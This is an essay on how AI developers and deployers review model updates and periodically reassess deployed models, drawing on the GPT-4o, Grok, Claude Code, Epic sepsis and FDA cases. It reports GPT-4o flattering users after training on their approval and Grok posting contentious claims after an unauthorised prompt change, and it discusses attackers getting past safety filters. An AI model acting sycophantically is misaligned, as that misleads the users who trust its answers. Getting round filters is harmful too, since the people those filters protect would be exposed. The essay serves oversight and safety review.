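OpenAI also tested the combined model. The results of its standard tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process didn't include a test for it.

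OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable measurements and a few people's unease. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was especially weak evidence because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used in training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the instructions was a useful stopgap because it was much faster than replacing the model.

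OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch review and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be small.

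These are sensible changes, but the account doesn't identify who made the launch decision or how much doubt from testers would now be enough to stop one. A reviewer could make vague doubts easier to act on by turning them into a test. If a tester feels a model is too agreeable, the team could write 200 requests in which a user describes a bad plan, then count how often the old and new versions endorse it. That might take a day or two, a small delay for an update to a product with so many users.

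### Changes that bypass review

A review can't help if someone can change the live system without it. In May 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions of Grok, the company's chatbot on the social media platform X, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa, as Newsday (2025) reported. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for instructions.

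Grok also questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, which xAI attributed to the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims* reports that this was the second time xAI had publicly acknowledged that an unauthorised change led Grok to give contentious answers. If so, xAI already knew that its controls could fail.

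xAI promised more checks, constant monitoring, measures to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, and publication of the instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publication helps outsiders notice a bad change, but only after it has happened, and only if the published text matches what Grok is using. The restriction on employees matters most. A company can set its software to reject any new instructions until a second person has approved that exact text, and to alert the safety team if the live text ever differs from the approved one.

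### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent, that went through testing or review but still made the product worse for some users. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, none of the changes involved retraining a model.

| Change | Evidence before release | What happened | Time until reversed or fixed |
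|---|---|---|---|
| March 4: less reasoning by default, to reduce long waits | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks | Users found the product less intelligent and preferred the old setting | 34 days |
| March 26: delete old reasoning when a user returns after more than an hour | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by staff | A bug deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful | 15 days |
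| April 16: instructions to write shorter messages | Several weeks of internal testing with no decline | A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation | 4 days |

Anthropic's tests predicted the effect of the first change fairly well, but the company misjudged how users would feel about it. A staged release with a simple way to compare the two settings might have revealed this sooner. A broader set of tests before release could have caught the problem with the third change. Anthropic found it by removing the instructions one line at a time and measuring the effect of each.

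The bug was harder to catch because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline with no clear starting date. A shared log of every change, with its date and the users affected, would make such investigations easier.

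Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system instructions. It also plans to have more staff use the exact public version. If a change could make the product less intelligent, Anthropic will release it gradually and allow time for problems to appear. A sentence about message length in those instructions had a measurable effect on two models, although many companies would expect looser controls for such a sentence.

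### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose version 4.2 makes a certain mistake in 1% of tasks, and Alder wants to know whether version 4.3 makes it in 2%. Alder accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). For a standard two-sided test, the number of independent trials needed for each version is about:

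n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials per version. With 300 trials per version, Alder would have less than a one in five chance of detecting that the mistake had become twice as common.

A small test is therefore likely to find "no significant difference" even if the new version is worse. If that result is enough to pass, a team can improve its chances by testing less. Alder should instead require the team to show, with a non-inferiority test, that any rise in the failure rate is smaller than a set margin. A team that runs too few trials will usually fail this test. If both versions really fail 1% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, about 1,200 trials per version give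 an 80% chance of passing, with a 5% chance of approving a version that is a full point worse.

This method is impractical for very rare failures. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, Alder would need about 235,000 trials per version. It would do better to check that the safeguards against those failures still work, and to have skilled attackers try to cause them.

### Which version to compare with

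The effects of small updates can add up, so Alder keeps the approved version as its baseline. This makes a gradual decline much easier to detect. If each of ten updates raises the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, detecting the first step, from 1% to 1.2%, takes about 43,000 trials per version. Detecting the total rise, from 1% to 3%, takes about 760. If Alder allowed a total rise of 0.5 points over the approved version, the third update would exceed the limit.

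Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for software that classifies patients. They tracked its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them, so every pair of updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the current version kept approving them, and both measures ended up much worse than at the start.

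But a fixed baseline also has a weakness. In another simulation, the proposed models first improved, then alternated between getting worse and better. The policy that compared them only with the original version performed worst, because an update could undo most of the earlier gains and still match the original. For example, if updates had cut Alder's failure rate from 3% to 1%, a bad update could bring it back to 3% and pass.

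Alder should therefore compare each update with both the approved version and the current one. Feng and colleagues also tested stricter policies that compared each update with every previously approved version. These policies controlled the decline, but comparing updates only with the current version worked better when the models were mostly improving, because it approved good updates more readily. Slower improvement is usually worth accepting to guard against dangerous failures in a frontier model.

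Their simulations mostly assumed that patients stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that statistical guarantees of this kind can fail when conditions change over time. An AI model's users and attackers change constantly, so old scores may not be a fair comparison. If version 4.2 resisted 95% of attacks in January and version 4.3 resists 90% in June, the attackers may simply have improved. Alder needs to keep the approved version working so that it can test both versions against June's attacks.

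### Approving changes in advance

Some changes are predictable enough that a company can agree in advance how they will be reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this approach for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without another application.

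FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, why, and how often.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, including the results a change must achieve.
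- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Testing should compare the modified device with both the original and the last modified version. If a change fails testing and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the result and doesn't make the change. FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles agreed with Canadian and British regulators, adds that a manufacturer should be able to detect a failing change and reverse or stop it.

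The agency reissued its guidance in August 2025. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, notes that the plan still has the same three parts and covers only changes that follow it exactly. A manufacturer that departs from the plan generally needs a new application.

For example, the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, updated it under a plan that the agency had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a margin, for particular groups of patients.

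Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers who counted them called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify the barriers. One barrier may be that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal to introduce similar plans, notes that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee their changes.

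### Advance approval for general-purpose models

Fibresolve performs one task, and doctors can compare its answers with a diagnosis. It is much harder to write a protocol that would catch every important effect of retraining a general-purpose model, because the model has thousands of uses, many without a clear right answer, and retraining it for one can affect the others.

The GPT-4o update shows the danger of advance approval. Suppose OpenAI had obtained approval to "improve helpfulness using customer ratings", with its existing launch tests as the protocol. The update did well on most of those tests, so it might have gone through with no further decision. The expert testers' doubts would have had even less influence than they did.

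Advance approval suits narrower changes to a general-purpose system. Alder could use it for the monthly retraining of its filter:

| Part of the plan | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Planned modification | Retrain the filter once a month on newly discovered attacks, with no change to the model, its tools or its users |
| Modification protocol | Test the new filter against the approved and current filters on 3,000 attacks and 3,000 legitimate requests. Stop if it misses noticeably more attacks than either, or blocks more than 2% of legitimate requests. Release it to 5% of customers for two days before everyone else. |
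| Impact assessment | The filter might block more legitimate security work or become worse at stopping old attacks. A yearly total of twelve updates could make it very different from the approved one. |

Alder should regularly replace some of the test attacks and keep all of them away from the people who train the filter. Otherwise, the team will gradually learn what the test contains, and the filter may do better on the test without improving elsewhere. The plan should also return the decision to the head of safety if an update fails or the team wants to change something else.

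Such plans should not cover new tools, new groups of users or training meant to make the model more capable. Alder can describe these changes in advance, but it can't know what a more capable model will do until it has one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act, which also exempts planned changes, doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be.

The FDA is considering how to handle medical devices built on generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, was open for comment until October 19, 2026, and doesn't set any policy. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by the consultancy Innolitics, one idea is to retest a modified device on the capabilities the manufacturer assessed before first selling it, and a change control plan is one way to arrange this. That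 could work for a device that only summarises X-ray reports, even if the underlying model can do much more.

### When the vendor changes the model

A deployer may have to review a change that it didn't choose and can't examine. The FDA faces this problem because many medical devices will rely on another company's general-purpose model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such a device might change because its maker updates it, the model keeps evolving, or the model's developer releases an update. The device maker still has to evaluate the finished product. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency is asking how device makers can detect and respond to the model developer's updates.

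The simplest protection is a contract for a fixed version, which the vendor may not alter or replace without the deployer's agreement. For a product like Claude Code, fixing the weights is not enough. The contract also needs to fix the system instructions, default settings, filters and handling of memory, or at least require notice before they change. Anthropic's three changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who connected directly to its models. A Claude Code user could therefore have kept the same model throughout while its instructions changed and its reasoning was reduced.

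A version that is held fixed keeps its flaws, and the vendor will eventually want to retire it. The deployer then needs enough notice to test the replacement while the old version still runs.

Suppose a hospital uses a vendor's model to summarise patient records, and 1% of the summaries omit an important drug allergy. To find out whether a new version would raise this to 2%, the hospital needs about 2,300 summaries from each version. If it has already checked the old version's summaries on the same kinds of records, and a nurse takes five minutes to check each new one, the work takes about 190 hours, or nearly five weeks for one nurse working full time. A two-week notice period would be enough only if at least three nurses shared the work, and would leave almost no time to fix any problems they found.

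Security repairs need an exception, because waiting five weeks to fix a serious vulnerability leaves every customer exposed. The vendor could make the repair at once and tell the hospital the same day what it changed. The hospital could then run a short test for the most dangerous errors and decide whether to keep using the model or have staff write the summaries until it knows more.

The hospital should also run a fixed set of test records regularly, in case the vendor changes the system without notice. This catches large changes quickly, but at 100 new test summaries a day, the hospital would need more than three weeks to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. It should save the outputs as well as the scores, since a sudden change in length or wording may be an earlier sign of a modification.

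Small deployers may not have the bargaining power to get any of these terms. They could instead run a model with published weights on their own machines, where it changes only when they change it. But they would then have to find and install security improvements themselves, and a small clinic may be worse at that than the vendor. A clinic that stays with the vendor can limit the model to work that staff can easily check and keep a way of doing that work without the model.

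## Periodic reassessment when the model has not changed

A clinic that keeps the same version of a model avoids surprise updates, but its approval of the model can still go out of date. The approval depends on what reviewers knew about the model's abilities, its users, its attackers and the data it would receive. That knowledge can become outdated even if the weights, filters and instructions stay the same. Since this doesn't trigger a modification review, only a scheduled reassessment ensures that someone reviews the model again.

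### How an approval goes out of date

The first tests may have underestimated the model. Suppose an attack has ten steps, Alder's flaw-finding model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and one failure ends the attack. The model completes 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its attacks. Then someone publishes a free program that makes any model check its work and try again, which raises success at each step to 95%. A customer who runs Alder's model inside that program can complete 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the attacks. Alder may not know the program exists.

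Progress in scaffolding, the software built around a model, is one reason OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Some of these techniques retrain the model, but others, such as giving it more computation per answer, leave its weights unchanged.

Tests can also be too easy to show a model's limits. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates of AI ability took human contractors eight hours or less, according to the research organisation's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If a model had completed them all, the results would have given only a minimum estimate of its ability.

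Users also find new uses for a model, and attackers can use newer models to write and test attacks on its filter. Evidence of harm may take longest to appear. If a chatbot's advice leads people to put off seeing a doctor, the effect might not show up in hospital records until years after release.

### The Epic sepsis model

Some of the best evidence on unchanged models comes from medicine. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record-keeping software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

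*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without sepsis, was 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported much better performance.

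The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, about one in eight of which involved sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Nothing suggests that the model had deteriorated. The University of Michigan attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis, since Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. A hospital could have found the gap by testing the model on its own patients before using it, so the case is partly an argument for better approvals. But once the study came out, hospitals already using the model had to decide whether to keep using it. They couldn't just rely on Michigan's conclusion, because the model's AUC in outside studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic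 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

A better alternative is another reason to reassess a model that has not changed. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the new version to its own patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. Some may have had good reasons, such as the work of switching, but a hospital with no review date could keep the old version without anyone deciding to.

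### When the data change

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in the three weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

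The researchers did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the alerts may have been correct. Nurses still had to respond to them, using procedures that hospitals had designed mostly for bacterial infections.

Slower changes are easier to miss. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Kopanitsa excluded any system whose owners had retrained it or changed its settings, so the results reflect changes around the models.

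The AUCs of all four systems fell by 0.02 to 0.07, but their calibration, or how well predicted risks match actual ones, worsened sooner and more consistently. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. The slopes started at about 1.0 and averaged between 0.69 and 0.89 after the first six months. In the simplest case, a slope of 0.7 means patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of about 18%. A model with this fault can still rank patients well, but a hospital that treats only patients above a fixed risk level will treat the wrong number of them.

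Missing and late inputs, such as recent laboratory results, were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients. The study was observational and covered four systems at one organisation, so it can't establish the cause or a typical rate of decline. But the average slope dropped by 0.08 in the first three months, which suggests that a first review after a year could be late.

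These figures show that good results from before release can stop being accurate even if the model doesn't change. They can't be used to predict how quickly the approval of a general-purpose model will become outdated, because such a model doesn't calculate a risk from a fixed list of inputs.

### How often developers look again

METR compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine addressed when or how often to test a model, and seven addressed how to draw out its full abilities. The more recent policies from Anthropic and OpenAI set definite intervals, as does the EU's Code of Practice.

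| | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is due | A Risk Report every three to six months | A decision every six months on whether to update the Model Report | An updated Model Report at least every six months |
| Models covered | All public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models | The most capable frontier models | The developer's most capable models on the EU market |
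| Exemptions | None stated for public models | Three | Three, on similar grounds |

Anthropic's schedule is the strictest of these because it continues to cover a public model that hasn't changed. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic publishes a report on June 30 that describes its models as of May 31, and then takes the full six months to publish the next, a trick discovered on June 1 for getting past its filters might not appear in a report until December 30, seven months later. Anthropic can include newer information and fix the filter at any time. But its two triggers for an earlier analysis both concern more capable or riskier models, so they don't cover new attacks on old ones.

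Anthropic may also analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. This avoids repetition, though reviewers could overlook an older model with weaker filters.

OpenAI considers an update unnecessary in three situations, the first of which is when the model's capabilities "have not materially changed" since the last update. Read narrowly, this exempts almost every unchanged model, including one with new users or a filter that attackers have learned to defeat. OpenAI could avoid this problem by counting abilities that appear only with new tools as capabilities, and by applying the exemption only after running new tests. The Code's exemption is narrower because it also depends on whether the model's tendencies and the tools and access available to it have changed.

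The second exemption applies when OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Sparing staff from updating a report makes sense if the old model is about to be retired, but it may stay in use for a year after its successor arrives. The release could also be delayed. A better rule would cancel the exemption if the new model doesn't come out on time and require a retirement date for the old one.

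Under the third exemption, OpenAI can skip the update if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed, as defined in an appendix to the Code. This saves work if the earlier assessment is recent, but if that assessment is out of date, its mistakes carry over to the second model.

OpenAI's "materially undermined" trigger can prompt an update to a report at any time, but only after someone notices a problem. It therefore does not replace a scheduled review, whose main purpose is to find such problems. The six-monthly decision is also about the report, so OpenAI could update it without anyone deciding again whether people should keep using the model.

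### What METR's doubling time implies

METR tracks AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

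If the best public models' time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six and 10 in twelve. A horizon of 27 hours, about the highest METR found, would reach roughly 86 hours after six months and 270 after a year.

With the same tools and time limits, version 4.2 will do what it did on the day Alder approved it. The calculation measures how quickly other models improve, and so how quickly any statement about them becomes unreliable.

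Some of Alder's assumptions become less reliable as a result. If its testers failed to get past the filter in two weeks with the help of the best public models, a team with next year's models might succeed in a day. But defenders get better tools too, and version 4.2 adds less to the total danger once every criminal can use a stronger model. A reassessment might therefore justify loosening a restriction as well as tightening one.

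Alder can turn the doubling time into a review interval by deciding how much change in other models it will tolerate between reviews. For a factor of k, the interval is 3.6 × log₂(k) months, which gives 3.6 months for a doubling, 5.7 for a tripling and 12 for a tenfold increase. The choice of factor is a judgment for Alder. But if Alder reviewed its assumptions about attackers only once a year, it would be accepting a tenfold change in what public models can do, which would be hard to defend for a model that finds security flaws.

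The formula treats equal multiples as equally important, which is only roughly true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond 30 minutes, where the best models now are, difficulty rose more evenly with each multiple.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% error in the doubling time would put growth over six months between about 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold.

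A more serious doubt is that the tests may not reflect ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times the actual horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. If the true doubling time were 7.2 months, the horizon would take a year to grow 3.2-fold, rather than the six months implied by METR's figure.

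Hacking probably resembles METR's tests more than most office work does, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked. Alder should therefore plan for the faster rate and review its assumptions about attackers at least every six months. An office that uses a model to summarise meetings could reasonably wait a year, unless something goes wrong sooner.

### What a reassessment should contain

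Alder's reviewer should begin with the approval file and check its assumptions one by one. Six months after the release of version 4.2, the results might look like this:

| Assumption in the approval | What the reviewer finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled team can't get past the filter in two weeks | A team using newer models does it in three days | Suspend the riskiest features until Alder has a stronger filter |
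| The model loses track of its work after an hour | A free program keeps it working for a day | Repeat the capability tests with that program |
| Alder has checked every customer's identity | Staff skipped the check for 40 customers during a busy week | Suspend those accounts and find out why it happened |
| Customers examine only their own software | Two consultancies examine their clients' software | Decide whether to approve this use |

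To reassess an unchanged model, someone has to test the same weights again with current tools and attacks, and with more time if customers now let the model work for longer. Rereading the old test results is not enough. If the file records the risk only as "low", it contains no assumptions to check, and Alder should rewrite it before renewing anything.

The reviewer next examines incidents, including complaints and near misses. Six months without reports is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If customers report one harmful incident in twenty, the chance of receiving no reports after 58 incidents is still about 5% (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05). The reviewer should therefore also look for harm directly, for example by reading a random sample of conversations where the privacy terms allow it.

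The 40 unchecked customers are a departure from a promised safeguard. Anthropic does not forbid such departures, but it requires its Risk Reports to cover noteworthy ones, even if temporary, and what they mean for the overall risk. The company commits either to keep the safeguards it described or to report the changes, and to try hard to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. Disclosure is useful, but if Alder skips the same check in two reviews in a row, the decider should assume the safeguard doesn't exist.

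Anthropic also promises to re-examine decisions to use certain models internally between reports, and to discuss whether those decisions still seem reasonable given new information. Alder could do the same for every public release, and this may show what kinds of evidence tend to mislead the company.

Finally, the head of safety decides afresh whether to keep the model in use, restrict it or withdraw it. The question should be whether Alder would approve the model today, allowing for the harm that withdrawal would do to people who now depend on it. Asking only whether there is enough evidence to withdraw would favour keeping the model in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* adds recalibration and retraining as responses to a deteriorating system. If a developer retrains the model, the changed model needs its own modification review.

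Alder might keep version 4.2 available for finding flaws, block it from writing exploits, and set the next review for three months later. It also needs a rule for a missed review. Alder could stop accepting new customers on the day the approval expires and begin a planned withdrawal a month later if there is still no decision. Switching the model off immediately because a committee failed to meet would be reckless, since hospitals use it.

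### Models that nobody can recall

Suppose Alder had published the weights of version 4.2. It could still repeat the tests, but it would have no logs of how people use the model and no way to fix the filter on their machines. Many users would have removed the filter anyway. If the reassessment found that the model could now help shut down a hospital, Alder couldn't withdraw it.

The review can still lead to useful action, although this won't affect the copies that criminals already have. Alder can take the files off its site, ask hosting companies to do the same, and stop selling access to the model. It can privately warn the makers of vulnerable software and give them time to fix the flaws before describing the danger publicly. The finding should also count against publishing the next model's weights.

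Deployers keep more control over a downloaded model than its developer does. A hospital that runs one can switch it off at its next reassessment, if it learns what Alder found. Alder should therefore maintain a public list of known problems for as long as many people use the model. Epic's experience suggests that some users will keep the old version even after the developer releases a better one.

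A later review can do little once the weights are published, so the first approval has to allow for changes that a hosted model's developer could respond to later. Testers should remove the safeguards, train the model further on dangerous material, and give it the best tools available, though they can't test it with tools that don't exist yet. If the model comes close to a dangerous capability threshold under those conditions, Alder should keep the weights private, or first offer hosted access for six months and see what people manage to do with it. Waiting holds back researchers and small companies that need their own copy, but Alder can publish the weights later if the results are good.

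### Fixed dates and continuous monitoring

A fixed schedule is a crude way to decide when to review a model. If faults start at random times, a six-monthly review that catches every fault will still find them three months late on average. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* criticises the older approach of validating a medical system once and then checking it periodically, because it assumes the system will stay fairly stable. Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient, and a six-monthly review would probably have come too late.

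Reviews on fixed dates can also become a formality. After three uneventful reviews, staff may copy the fourth from the third and change the date. This takes time they could have spent on a model with real problems.

Monitoring has its own delays, though. In Kopanitsa's study, hospitals could wait up to two weeks to learn whether a patient had developed sepsis, and up to eight weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Missing inputs gave an earlier warning, but a warning helps only if someone is responsible for responding to it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that many of them recommend monitoring without fully specifying which results should lead to action, how often to review, or who is accountable. In one set of implementation frameworks it describes, 84% addressed planning and only 24% addressed improvement after deployment. *Digital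 infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that hospitals may keep using a model without noticing that it is getting worse, and recommends assigning responsibility for monitoring and setting "stop rules".

Some reasons for reassessment also don't show up in monitoring. Alder's monitoring can count blocked attacks, but it can't detect an attack that the filter fails to recognise, or an ability that no customer has tried yet. It also can't show that Alder has been measuring the wrong thing, as Epic did when it tested its model against billing codes. Someone has to look for these problems deliberately, and without a scheduled date, urgent work will usually come first.

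Alder can use both. A serious alarm would bring the reassessment forward, and the date would apply only if no alarm had already led to a full review. To make copying harder, each reassessment could include at least one attack or test that nobody had tried on the model, chosen by someone who took no part in the last review.

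## What binds a developer to its own checkpoints

Suppose Alder's policy forbids releasing a model if a skilled team gets past its filter within two weeks. The team succeeds on the ninth day of testing. Alder then shortens the required period to one week, which the filter had withstood, and the head of safety approves the release the next day. The file is complete, a named person made the decision, and the model met the criterion in force that day.

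Some accountability remains. An investigator could ask who changed the rule, what they knew on Wednesday, and whether they would have changed it if the filter had held. But she can ask only if she knows an older rule existed. If Alder replaced the document on its website, she would see a model that passed its test. Alder has also lost the benefit of setting its criteria before anyone knew the result.

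### Law, contract, scrutiny and reputation

Four things might stop Alder from making the change, or make it pay for doing so.

| What binds Alder | Who can act | Effect on Wednesday's change |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A regulator or attorney general | Depends on whether the law restricts changes or only requires Alder to publish them |
| Contract | The customer or investor who signed it | None on the contract, if it fixes the criteria as they stood at signing |
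| Outside scrutiny | Auditors, journalists and researchers | They can expose the change if they can see both versions |
| Reputation | Customers, staff and investors | They may leave, if they hear about the change and care about it |

Contracts are the least used of these and could be strict. A hospital's contract could let it refuse any version of Alder's model that had not passed the two-week test, even if Alder later changed its policy. But the hospital could give up this right in return for a discount, and people attacked by criminals using the model have no contract with Alder.

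Scrutiny and reputation depend on each other, because an auditor who finds the change can't punish Alder, and customers can react only if they hear about it. Even when everyone knows about the change, the reaction may be mild if the company gives reasons many people accept.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic made the best-known change of this kind on February 24, 2026. Since 2023, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy implied Anthropic would stop developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before they reached the next level. Version 3.0 removed that language.

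The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list is fairly modest and includes keeping the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic now promises only to work towards.

In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on the Roadmap's goals but does not treat them as firm commitments. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report them. A Risk Report must explain why Anthropic went ahead with its models, so the company could report that the risk was too high and release a model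 anyway.

Anthropic (2026) reported mixed results from its old policy. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons requests, which it began using in May 2025. But the thresholds were much vaguer than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also doubted that a company could meet the highest security standards alone.

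Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also objected that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to stop work for years, so they had a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky had felt this pressure but did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

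Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would do much good while the evidence is ambiguous. Rivals would take the lead, and the company that paused would look alarmist. A promise written years in advance may require the wrong action when the time comes. He prefers goals that are difficult but achievable, because he thinks people work harder towards those than towards goals they consider hopeless.

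### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics say Anthropic made a commitment that required little of it at the time, then dropped it when it might have become burdensome. Anthropic's defenders can point to an escape clause in a footnote. The clause's first version, according to Williams and Freund, covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version covered any rival that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under that wording, Anthropic could have weakened its safeguards in fairly ordinary competitive conditions.

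The clause makes it hard to show that Anthropic broke the terms of its policy. The critics have a better case that people reasonably believed the pause was binding. Many did, and Anthropic did not correct them, as Karnofsky largely accepts. Anyone who took a job at Anthropic because of that commitment could feel misled even though the clause was there in a footnote.

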